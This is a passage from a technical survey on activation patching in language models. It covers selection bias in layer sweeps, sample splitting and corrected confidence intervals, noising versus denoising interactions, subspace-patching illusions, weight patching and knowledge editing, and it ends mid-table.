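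3. **Freeze the comparison.** Before looking at the reporting prompts, the researcher writes down the site, the direction of the patch, the score, the averaging rule, the control and any rule for dropping prompts.
4. **Run it once on the reporting prompts**, and report the result whatever it is.

Let $\bar D_j$ be the mean advantage of site $j$ on the reporting prompts. The choice of $J$ depends only on the selection prompts, which are independent of the reporting prompts, so learning that $j$ won does not change the distribution of $\bar D_j$:

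$$E[\bar D_J \mid J = j] = E[\bar D_j] = \theta_j$$

The estimate for the frozen site is therefore unbiased, no matter how many sites the sweep compared, and the ordinary confidence interval is valid without a correction.

### Leaks between the two sets

The proof fails if the reporting prompts influence any choice. This can happen when the researcher uses all the prompts to shortlist sites, for example by attribution patching, and only then splits the prompts. The brain-imaging researchers who selected voxels before dividing their data made the same mistake.

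Trying a second layer on the reporting prompts also introduces selection bias. For example, a researcher might split 100 prompts evenly between choosing among 32 layers and reporting the chosen layer's effect, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for the paired differences. If layer 15 does worse than hoped on the 50 reporting prompts, the researcher may try layer 14 on the same prompts and report the better of the two. When the layers are equally good and their errors have correlation 0.5, this overstates the advantage by about 0.02 on average. Changing the control or the exclusion rule after seeing the result can have a similar effect.

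Bias from shared templates is harder to notice. Suppose the prompts come from 10 templates, with five prompts from each template in each set, and the differences for two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. If all 32 layers are equally good, the winner's score on the selection prompts is 0.095 too high on average. Its score on the reporting prompts is still 0.065 too high, because a layer that happened to do well on those 10 templates does well on them again. A random split therefore removes only about a third of the bias. Splitting by template, so that no template appears in both sets, removes all of it. If the claim is only about those 10 templates, however, their quirks are part of the true effect and a random split is fine.

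Mueller and colleagues use a private test set in the MIB benchmark to guard against repeated attempts. Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and try them on a public test set. They then upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on the private set. For the Mary and John task, the private prompts use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test sets. A lower private score could therefore come from the new words as well as from selection on the public data.

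A private test set no longer prevents selection bias if researchers also use it for selection. A team that uploads 20 versions of a circuit and reports the highest private score has in effect run a sweep on the private set.

### Cross-fitting and nested cross-validation

Splitting uses each prompt either to choose a site or to measure its effect, while cross-fitting uses each prompt for both. The researcher chooses a site on half A and measures its effect on half B, then chooses a site on half B and measures its effect on half A, and averages the two results.

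The search may choose different sites on the two halves of the prompts. Suppose it chooses layer 14 using half A and layer 15 using half B. Layer 14 has an advantage of 0.22 on half B, and layer 15 has an advantage of 0.18 on half A. The average, 0.20, estimates how good a site the search finds on average when it has half the prompts, not the advantage of either layer.

If both halves choose layer 14, cross-fitting does not correct the estimate for that layer. With equal halves, the average of the two measurements is layer 14's mean over all the prompts, which is exactly the score that the full sweep reported if layer 14 also won that sweep. Cross-fitting removes the bias only on average over many datasets, because the halves disagree in some of them and the measurements then tend to be low. A researcher who reports the cross-fitted value only when the halves agree brings the selection bias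 back.

The two measurements are also correlated, because each half of the data is used to choose the layer for one and to estimate the effect for the other. With two equally good layers whose errors are independent, the correlation is 0.32, and a standard error that ignores it is 13% too small. With 32 such layers, the correlation is 0.14 and the standard error is 6% too small.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, 20,000 times for each setting. Splitting and cross-fitting both estimated the chosen treatment's effect with almost no bias. When the treatments were equally good, the split intervals had close to 95% coverage, while coverage for the cross-fitted intervals could fall below that in small samples. With yes/no outcomes, the split intervals also had coverage below 95% in small samples, which matters for patching studies that score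 each answer as right or wrong. When one treatment was far better, the uncorrected estimate often had the smallest average squared error, because there was little bias to remove.

Nested cross-validation extends cross-fitting to searches that have settings of their own, such as the recovery threshold for a band:

1. Divide the templates into, say, 10 groups and set one group aside.
2. On the other nine, choose the settings by a further round of splitting, then run the search with those settings.
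3. Measure the chosen site on the group set aside.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, and average the 10 results.

Choosing the settings in step 2 keeps that choice from biasing the measurement. Suppose the 10 searches select layer 14 six times, layer 15 three times and layer 11 once. The average then describes the search procedure run on 90% of the prompts, and the counts show how much the selected layer varies. Any two searches share eight of their nine groups, so an interval that treats the 10 results as independent may be too narrow. To report an effect for layer 14 itself, the researcher still needs prompts that no search has used.

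### Bands and frozen layers in one study

Tai's study of maths problems where the model was misled, which compared clean donors with random ones, also separated selecting a layer from reporting its effect. In the selection stage, Tai patched every other layer plus the last one, for a total of 15 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 17 in Llama3-8B. Each sweep used 30 problems, except in the Qwen2.5 case with wrong examples, which had 19.

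Tai first tested whether the choice of layer mattered at all, using the spread in recovery between the best and worst layers. Chance alone produces a spread. If each of 15 layers had a 40% chance of repairing any given problem, independently of the other layers, the average spread on 30 problems would be about 31 percentage points. Tai therefore used a permutation test, shuffling the layer labels 5,000 times while preserving how easy each problem was to repair. Every shuffled dataset has its own best and worst layer, so the test accounts for picking those layers after seeing the results. In three cases, the real spread was larger than almost all the shuffled ones (p < 0.001), even after a correction for trying five patch lengths.

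The test shows that layers differ, but not which layer is best or how large its effect is. Tai next divided each set of problems at random into halves, 5,000 times. On one half, the layers with a recovery of at least 30% formed a band. With 15 problems in a half, that means at least five repairs. On the other half, Tai subtracted the average recovery outside the band from the average inside it. The first three rows are the cases that passed the permutation test:

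| Case | Spread, points | Held-out gap, points | Middle 95% of splits | Same peak layer in both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, riddle | 57 | 32.6 | 19.3 to 43.3 | 33.3% |
| Llama3, wrong examples | 57 | 45.1 | 30.2 to 60.3 | 0% |
| Llama3, riddle | 40 | 17.7 | 4.0 to 34.6 | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong examples | 32 | 5.5 | −9.2 to 20.0 | 51.7% |

In the first three cases, layers that did well on one half also did well on the other, although the halves often disagreed about the peak. Tai concludes that the stable estimand is the band rather than the exact layer. A check on numerical precision supports this. The main Qwen2.5 riddle sweep, run with the model's weights compressed to four bits, peaked at layer 26. With 16-bit weights, the peak moved to layer 20, but every tested layer from 18 upwards except layer 24 (23%) still had a recovery of at least 30%.

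The agreement rates are harder to interpret, because both halves come from the same 30 problems. Suppose two layers stand out, the later one repairs exactly one more problem in total, and ties go to the earlier layer. Both halves can favour the later layer only if it leads by at least two problems overall, and both can favour the earlier layer only if it at least ties overall. Neither is the case, so the halves can never agree. Two nearly equal layers can therefore produce an agreement rate of 0%, even though two fresh samples might agree about half the time.

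Tai describes the ranges in the table as variability between splits, not as independent replications, because all 5,000 splits use the same 30 problems. The ranges are not confidence intervals either. The gap also compares the band with all the other layers, some of which restore almost nothing, so it is an easier test than a comparison with a good control.

#### From 60% to 40%

In the Qwen2.5 riddle case, Tai froze layer 26 and measured it again on larger sets:

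| Stage | Repaired | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 76% |
| Frozen rerun | 47 of 100 | 47% | 37.5% to 56.7% |
| Audit | 40 of 100 | 40% | about 31% to 50% |

Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is limited. Tai states that the sweep and the audit used different problems, but does not say whether the rerun shared problems with either. If the rerun included all 30 sweep problems with the same results, the other 70 would have a recovery of 29 / 70, or 41%, close to the audit's 40%. The rerun and the audit may also share problems, because audits reused earlier problems that still qualified. If they do, they are not independent evidence that recovery fell.

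Sampling error could also explain the whole decline. The fall from the sweep to the audit is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 40, so even a layer chosen in advance could show a fall this large by chance. In the Llama3 riddle case, the frozen layer's recovery was 39% in the rerun and 45% in the audit. The audits still give better estimates, because the frozen layer was not selected using their problems.

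A replication can also disappoint for reasons other than selection. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) examines a job-training experiment at 13 US sites. The best site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried its programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by an average of $1,135. Correcting the original estimate for selection hardly changed it, so the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure. The new sites differed in how they ran the programme, whom they recruited and what jobs were available locally. Similarly, a patched layer's effect may change if the reporting prompts differ in kind from the selection prompts. When Tai used layer 26 on problems from MATH-500, a different set of maths problems, without choosing the layer again, it repaired 13 of 50. Because those problems come from a different population, the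 result is little evidence of how inflated the 60% was.

#### An error allowance of 20%

Tai allows a 5% chance of error in the selection stage and 15% in the audit, which compares the clean donor with three controls at 5% each. The chance of a wrong label for a case can therefore be as high as 20%, even though each interval has the usual 95% level. Across the three cases that passed the permutation test, the chance of at least one wrong label could be as high as 60%. The actual error rates may be much lower than these limits. A stricter audit, with 98.3% intervals, lowers the limit for one case to 10%.

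### Using every prompt for both jobs

Other methods choose the site and report its effect on the same prompts, then adjust the interval for the search.

#### Bonferroni and the largest deviation

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 32 layers, each layer's interval has an error rate of 0.05 / 32, or 0.16%, so it extends 3.16 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The chance that any of the 32 intervals misses its layer's true effect is then at most 5%, and this limit also covers the interval of whichever layer is chosen. Asiaee suggests this correction for scans of many components, and also recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates to show how selection affects confidence.

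Bonferroni ignores the similarity between layers, which reduces the room for luck. A bootstrap of the largest deviation takes it into account:

1. Resample the prompts, or whole templates, keeping each prompt's 32 differences together.
2. For every layer, subtract its original mean from its new mean and divide by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 32 results, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the value that 95% of the recorded numbers do not exceed.

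This critical value replaces 3.16. Centring each layer on its own original mean is essential. Berman and colleagues show that an ordinary bootstrap of the winning score is unreliable when the leading candidates are tied.

Both intervals are still centred on the winner's inflated score.

#### Correcting only for serious competitors

A site that trails far behind the winner had almost no chance of winning, so correcting for it makes the interval unnecessarily wide. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a zoom correction that concentrates on the sites near the top. A simple version starts with the Bonferroni half-width for all sites. If the weakest site trails the winner by more than four half-widths, the method sets it aside, deducts a small amount from the permitted error and recalculates the half-width for the remaining sites. It repeats this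 until the weakest remaining site is too close to the winner to set aside, then uses the final half-width for the lower end of the interval. For the upper end, a gap of two half-widths is enough to set a site aside.

With 100 prompts, 32 layers and a standard deviation of 0.31, the Bonferroni half-width is 0.098. If all layers score within 0.20 of the winner, the zoom correction gives the same half-width. If three layers lead and the other 29 are 0.50 behind the winner, its half-width falls to 0.074, almost the same as for a sweep of three layers.

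Zrnic and Fithian also prove that the interval covers the effect of the truly best site. Their method also gives a set of sites that contains the truly best one with 95% probability. The set consists of all sites whose scores are within two lower half-widths of the top score. In the example with three leaders, these are the layers within 0.15 of the winner. The set is an alternative to Tai's threshold band, and contains the layers that could plausibly be the best instead of those that work well enough.

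#### Conditional intervals

The corrections so far guarantee that the interval covers the winner's effect in 95% of sweeps, averaged over all winners. This is weaker than a guarantee about the named site. Suppose a weak layer wins 3% of sweeps, always by luck, and the interval misses its true effect whenever it wins. The interval could still cover the winner's effect in 97% of sweeps. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that a claim about one particular treatment, made because it won, needs a guarantee for the cases where that treatment wins. Sample splitting provides this guarantee.

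Conditional methods also avoid selection bias, but use all the data. Andrews and colleagues use the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score then follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. For each possible true effect, the researcher calculates the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one under this truncated distribution. The 95% interval contains the effects for which that probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The effect for which it is 50% is a corrected estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low.

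Suppose the winner's measured advantage is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.031. An uncorrected interval runs from 0.19 to 0.31. The conditional result depends on how close the runner-up is:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| 0.245 | 0.12 | −0.46 to 0.29 |

The estimated effect needs no correction when the best layer scores clearly above the others, but the interval is almost useless when the lead is narrow. Narrow leads will be common in layer sweeps because neighbouring layers often have similar scores. The correlation between their errors also changes the cut-off point, so a real analysis needs to estimate that correlation.

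Andrews and colleagues also found that conditional intervals were much wider when they selected neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones by the estimated later incomes of children who grew up there. Uncorrected intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, and conditional intervals averaged 21.46. A hybrid method, which uses a simultaneous interval to limit how wide the conditional one can become, averaged 3.58. But the hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over possible winners, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes.

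Bakshi and colleagues keep the conditional guarantee and shorten the interval by adding randomness to the choice of site. Their method usually picks the site with the highest score, but sometimes picks a close rival, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the rival's score falls further behind. Because the researcher knows these probabilities exactly, the correction for selection is easier to calculate and less extreme. In one simulation, ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, and the randomised choices were nearly as good as always picking the top score. The researcher has to accept the first random draw, because redrawing until a preferred layer comes up would invalidate the guarantee.

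#### Shrinkage

A researcher can also correct the estimate by shrinkage, which moves every site's score towards the average of all sites. The scores move further when they differ little beyond what noise would produce. If all 32 layers seem equally good, the winner's estimate ends up near the overall mean, as it should. But shrinkage understates the effect of a layer that really is far better than the rest. Shrinkage intervals also depend on assumptions about how true effects vary. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, Andrews and colleagues found that these intervals covered the true effect from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone.

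### What each method costs

The methods are easiest to compare on the running example of 100 independent prompts, 32 layers and a standard deviation of 0.31. If any two recoveries on the same prompt have correlation 0.7, the advantages of two layers over the same control have correlation 0.5. The largest-deviation method then has a critical value of about 3.03.

| Method | Prompts used to choose | Half-width of the 95% interval |
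|---|---|---|
| No correction (invalid after a sweep) | 100 | 0.061 |
| Split, 30 to choose and 70 to report | 30 | 0.073 |
| Split, 50 to choose and 50 to report | 50 | 0.086 |
| Largest deviation | 100 | 0.094 |
| Bonferroni | 100 | 0.098 |

Estimating the effect on half of the prompts multiplies the standard error by √2, so an equal split gives a narrower interval than a correction on all the prompts whenever the corrected critical value is above 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. The Bonferroni critical value exceeds this from nine candidates onward. With 1,056 heads and MLP blocks, the Bonferroni interval has a half-width of 0.126, while the split interval's half-width stays at 0.086 however many sites the sweep compares. For 32 layers, the largest-deviation method gives a narrower interval than the equal split only if the correlation between the layers' advantages is roughly 0.8 or higher. The zoom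 correction gives a narrower interval than the split when few layers are close to the winner, as in the example with three leaders.

Splitting the prompts gives a narrower interval but may choose a worse site, because fewer prompts are used to choose it. If one layer's true advantage is 0.10 higher than that of the other 31, a sweep on all 100 prompts picks it about 99% of the time, compared with about 85% for a sweep on 50. The loss can be larger when the data are noisier. In simulations based on the job-training experiment, Andrews and colleagues found that using half of the data to choose the site lowered the chosen site's average true effect by more than 25%.

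This trade-off exists only when prompts are scarce. A sweep takes 32 patched runs per prompt, but estimating the chosen site's effect takes only two, one for the frozen site and one for its control. If the task is built from templates, the researcher can sweep all 100 prompts and then write 500 new ones from new templates. Testing the new prompts takes 1,000 patched runs, less than a third of the sweep's 3,200, and gives a half-width of 0.027 if the new prompts are independent. New prompts are harder to find when only some qualify. Tai had to go through 404 problems to collect 100 that Llama3 solved normally but got wrong with the riddle added.

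## What a confirmed site shows about the computation

If a researcher fixes the choice of site and then finds that it has a clear advantage over a control on new prompts, replacing the activation at that site does change the model's output on prompts of that kind. It doesn't follow that the site would contribute the same amount if another component changed, that the model normally uses the site, or that the site computed the information it holds.

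### How a site's effect depends on the other components

A patch replaces one component's output while the rest of the model still processes the prompt it was given. The residual stream also carries information around the patched component, so later layers receive a mixture of the new activation and everything else in the stream. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out how this mixing changes the measured effect.

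Let $Y(r,s)$ be the score when everything that bypasses the site comes from run $r$ and the site's own output comes from run $s$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Denoising restores the site in a corrupted run, and noising corrupts it in a clean run:

$$\text{denoising} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

The difference between the two is the interaction:

$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

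The interaction measures how much the site's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted to the clean prompt. In the earlier AND case, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and in the OR case it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the site's pure effect and treat the noising effect as the pure effect plus the interaction. The word "pure" is partly a convention, because the denoising effect also depends on the rest of the model, which stays in its corrupted state.

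They also show what makes the interaction large:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_{\text{site}}^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_{\text{rest}}$$

One $\delta$ term is the change in the site's output between the two prompts, and the other is the change in everything that bypasses the site. The term $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the score. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar, and zero when the later layers respond linearly.

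In these measurements, noising and denoising ranked heads less similarly when the corrupted prompt differed more from the original. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. On the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Tiny transformers compiled from known programs are a poor guide to how well the rankings agree, since 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested had practically no interactions.

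The next table shows the effects of six heads from the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, in logits and averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. Ranks are among all 144 heads. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the name | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Copies the name | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
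| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | Carries the repeated-name signal | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | Lowers the right name | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring head 9.9 alone in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) has little effect, because the rest of the model largely makes up for the loss. Head 8.6 has the largest noising effect, yet restoring it alone achieves nothing, because its signal is only useful when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt.

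A noising sweep and a denoising sweep can each return a best site that the other ranks far lower, and both results could still replicate on new prompts. Making the corrupted prompt more similar to the clean one brings the two rankings closer together, but it can also hide a head that would otherwise rank highly. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, noising leaves head 5.5 out of the top 26, although the head ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

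### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found backup heads by removing the three heads that copy the name and looking for other heads that then had a noticeable effect on the output. They labelled eight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising effect of each, first with the three name-copying heads intact and then with their outputs replaced by those from the unrelated-names prompt. The table shows four of the eight, along with head 10.7:

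| Head | Effect with the name-copying heads intact | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Heads 10.2 and 10.6 behave as backups should, becoming more useful once the main heads are gone. Head 11.2 switches from hurting to helping. Head 10.10 contributes the same amount either way, as do two others that Wang and colleagues described as similar to the name-copying heads. These three seem to work alongside the main heads instead of replacing them. The largest change comes from a head that isn't a backup, 10.7, which normally pushes against the right name but stops when the name-copying heads are gone.

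A small effect at a single site is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that site, because another site may compensate for its removal. In the task of continuing a range of years, removing the MLP block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

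Whole groups of heads can interact too. Removing the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

### Mechanisms that single-site patches can't tell apart

Kadu and colleagues ask which descriptions of a mechanism a patching experiment could distinguish at all. Take two heads, A and B, where A feeds B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Suppose both are 0 in the clean run and B simply copies A. Here are two candidate mechanisms and what they predict for the output:

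| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | $a + b + a(b - a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The first two rows are ordinary single-site patches, and the mechanisms agree on both. They would agree for any other patched values too, because the extra term $a(b-a)$ is zero whenever B copies A or A stays clean. In general, if B recomputes to $b = ma + c$ and the clean value of A is $a_0$, single-site patches can't detect the term

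$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The researcher cannot distinguish the two mechanisms by adding prompts, only by running an experiment that sets both heads. With more sites, single-site patches leave a larger share of the possible formulas' dimensions undetermined. If the researcher considers every formula up to the third degree and the sites are connected by straight-line relations like this one, the patches leave 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined for two sites (30.0%) and 40 of 56 for five sites (71.4%).

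In a trained model, activations scatter around such a line, so the term is never completely hidden. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention outputs. They calculated the mean square of the hidden term over the states that each experiment reached. In 171 runs, this mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched one at a time. In 180 runs, the ratio between the two was higher than for 95% of random terms tested on the same run.

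These counts show how visible an interaction would be, but not whether one exists or how strong it is. The runs also share prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues designed the analysis after seeing the data.

The test reported earlier measured an actual interaction by running the two missing interventions on the Mary and John circuit. Changing a head that carries the repeated-name signal altered the effect of a name-copying head by a median of 2.62%, or 0.007 logits. No single combination in these runs changed it by more than about 0.30 logits. For this pair of heads, a researcher could reuse the single-site measurement with little error on average.

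This is compatible with the large interactions in the previous tables. Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched everything around a head from corrupted to clean. Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and held the name-copying head's output constant, so the earlier head could not affect it. The 2.62% therefore shows that the two outputs combine almost additively once the heads have written them, but not that the heads work independently.

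Kadu and colleagues also could not have predicted the result from single-site data. They fitted a third-degree formula to those data and used it to predict the interactions. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

### Patches that open an unused route

Some researchers patch only one direction of an activation to try to isolate a single feature. The patch sets the activation's component along that direction to the donor's value and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can produce the intended output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

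Their toy network copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

We now patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values in the receiving run are (1, 0, 1). The donor's first unit is higher by 4 and its second is the same. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the answer.

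Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, using prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has an intended effect, in this case giving the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference, where 0% is no change and values above 100% mean that the model typically switches to the wrong name. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the next step of the computation.

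| Patch at the last token | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, patching the learned direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it vanishes when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole activation does nothing useful. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because no information at that position can bypass it.

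#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these patches reveal facts about how networks spread information over many units. Inputs almost always move activations partly along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part.

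Wu and colleagues' main example is the third unit in the toy network, which everyone accepts as genuine. When they remove the disconnected part of its direction and repeat the patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit. But the output is this low only because the shortened direction is left at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss even larger, but rescaling actually brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so this toy network can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

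Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The learned direction in the MLP block reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only learns to return one answer and would probably fail on other facts.

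The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where 70% of predictions changed as intended. They found little of it in the MLP block, where only 4% did. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper.

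#### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the table, the learned direction has a larger effect than the activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an effect in the opposite direction.

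On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction of the final state moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state, so the rest of the state must move the output in the opposite direction by roughly twice the full effect. The usual training objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the full effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

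A very large effect is not evidence that a learned direction has isolated a feature well. Comparing the direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same site, which involves no training, is a better test. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, this comparison shows that the MLP direction is misleading, because patching the whole MLP activation has no useful effect.

### Carrying a signal and producing it

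Even when a patch works through the normal route, the site may only pass on what another component computed. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* gives a clear example from Qwen2.5-7B, on a task of picking the larger of two numbers. Head 14 had by far the largest recovery of any head in layer 14. But this head attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies it to the position of the second. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the numbers, some of them only for particular ranges. A researcher who swept only the heads might have concluded that the model compares the numbers in head 14.

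In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles by copying weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, and copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model.

Suppose training changed an early neuron, and a later head with unchanged weights passes on the neuron's signal. Activation patching gives the head a high score because copying its activation transfers the signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect, since training didn't change them. To recreate the signal by copying weights, you have to copy the neuron's.

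Sun and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that represents an instruction by averaging the difference between prompts with and without it. They then measured how far each transplant moved the base model towards that direction. When the instruction was to answer in English capitals, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers.

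Follow-up tests suggest that the heads gather and route a signal that the early neurons help to create. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

Sun and colleagues also traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that feed them. On average, these neurons overlapped by 0.51 with those that weight patching had picked for this instruction, and by 0.35 across six instructions. But both searches multiply weight changes by gradients, so they aren't independent.

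Weight patching compares two models, so it finds what training changed but misses components that both models share and need. Testing every neuron exactly also takes too long, so Sun and colleagues rank neurons by a gradient estimate. In a model with 13 billion parameters, only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons by this estimate were also in the top 1,000 by exact testing.

### Where to edit the weights

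Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. It seemed natural to change a fact at the place where patching shows the model recalls it.

Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), and their result is now a standard warning. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) summarises it as finding no correlation between the success of an edit and the location found by tracing. Edits could work well in layers where tracing showed no sign of the fact.

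The dormant routes offer one explanation. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any patch along one direction in an MLP block, a simple change to the block's weights produces the same output at that token. An edit may therefore succeed by opening a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. In GPT-2 XL, they found that replacing the patch with this weight change made almost no difference to the model's predictions.

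Later evidence suggests that the relationship between tracing scores and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing scores had already dropped.

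The traced layer can also depend on how the researcher words the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Each result comes from a single prompt, so some of this variation may be noise. Even so, a researcher who used one such trace to choose which layer to edit might have chosen a different layer with another wording.

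Similarly, *Specialist Mediators* compared adapters and found that the layers patching picked weren't reliably the best ones to train.

### Whether the model uses the change elsewhere

An intervention can also reliably produce the right answers without giving the model the information behind them. In *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on tasks where it had to choose the cheapest option that satisfied a rule. For example, one permission profile might allow a service that another forbids. The model's history contained one profile, and the intervention was meant to make the model act as if its history contained the other.

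The intervention was a learned vector, added to the residual stream at one token in block 60 of 64. Sun and Kazakov trained a separate vector for each case on eight menus of options, rewarding only the identifier of the right option. After fixing their protocol, they generated 32 new worlds, each with its own conditions and menus, and trained new vectors for them. They then tested the vectors in three ways:

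- **Familiar menus** came from the training set.
- **Recombined menus** used the same identifiers and facts but matched them differently, so that the right choice changed.
- **Eligibility questions** asked whether a given option satisfied the rule, without asking the model to choose one.

The table gives counts out of 128. For comparison, the last column shows the results when Sun and Kazakov simply told the model about the new condition in the prompt.

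| | No edit | Learned edit | Told in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, familiar menus | 35 | 119 | 65 |
| Right choice, recombined menus | 37 | 30 | 65 |
| Old trained choice, recombined menus | 6 | 33 | 7 |
| Right answer, eligibility questions | 24 | 24 | 96 |

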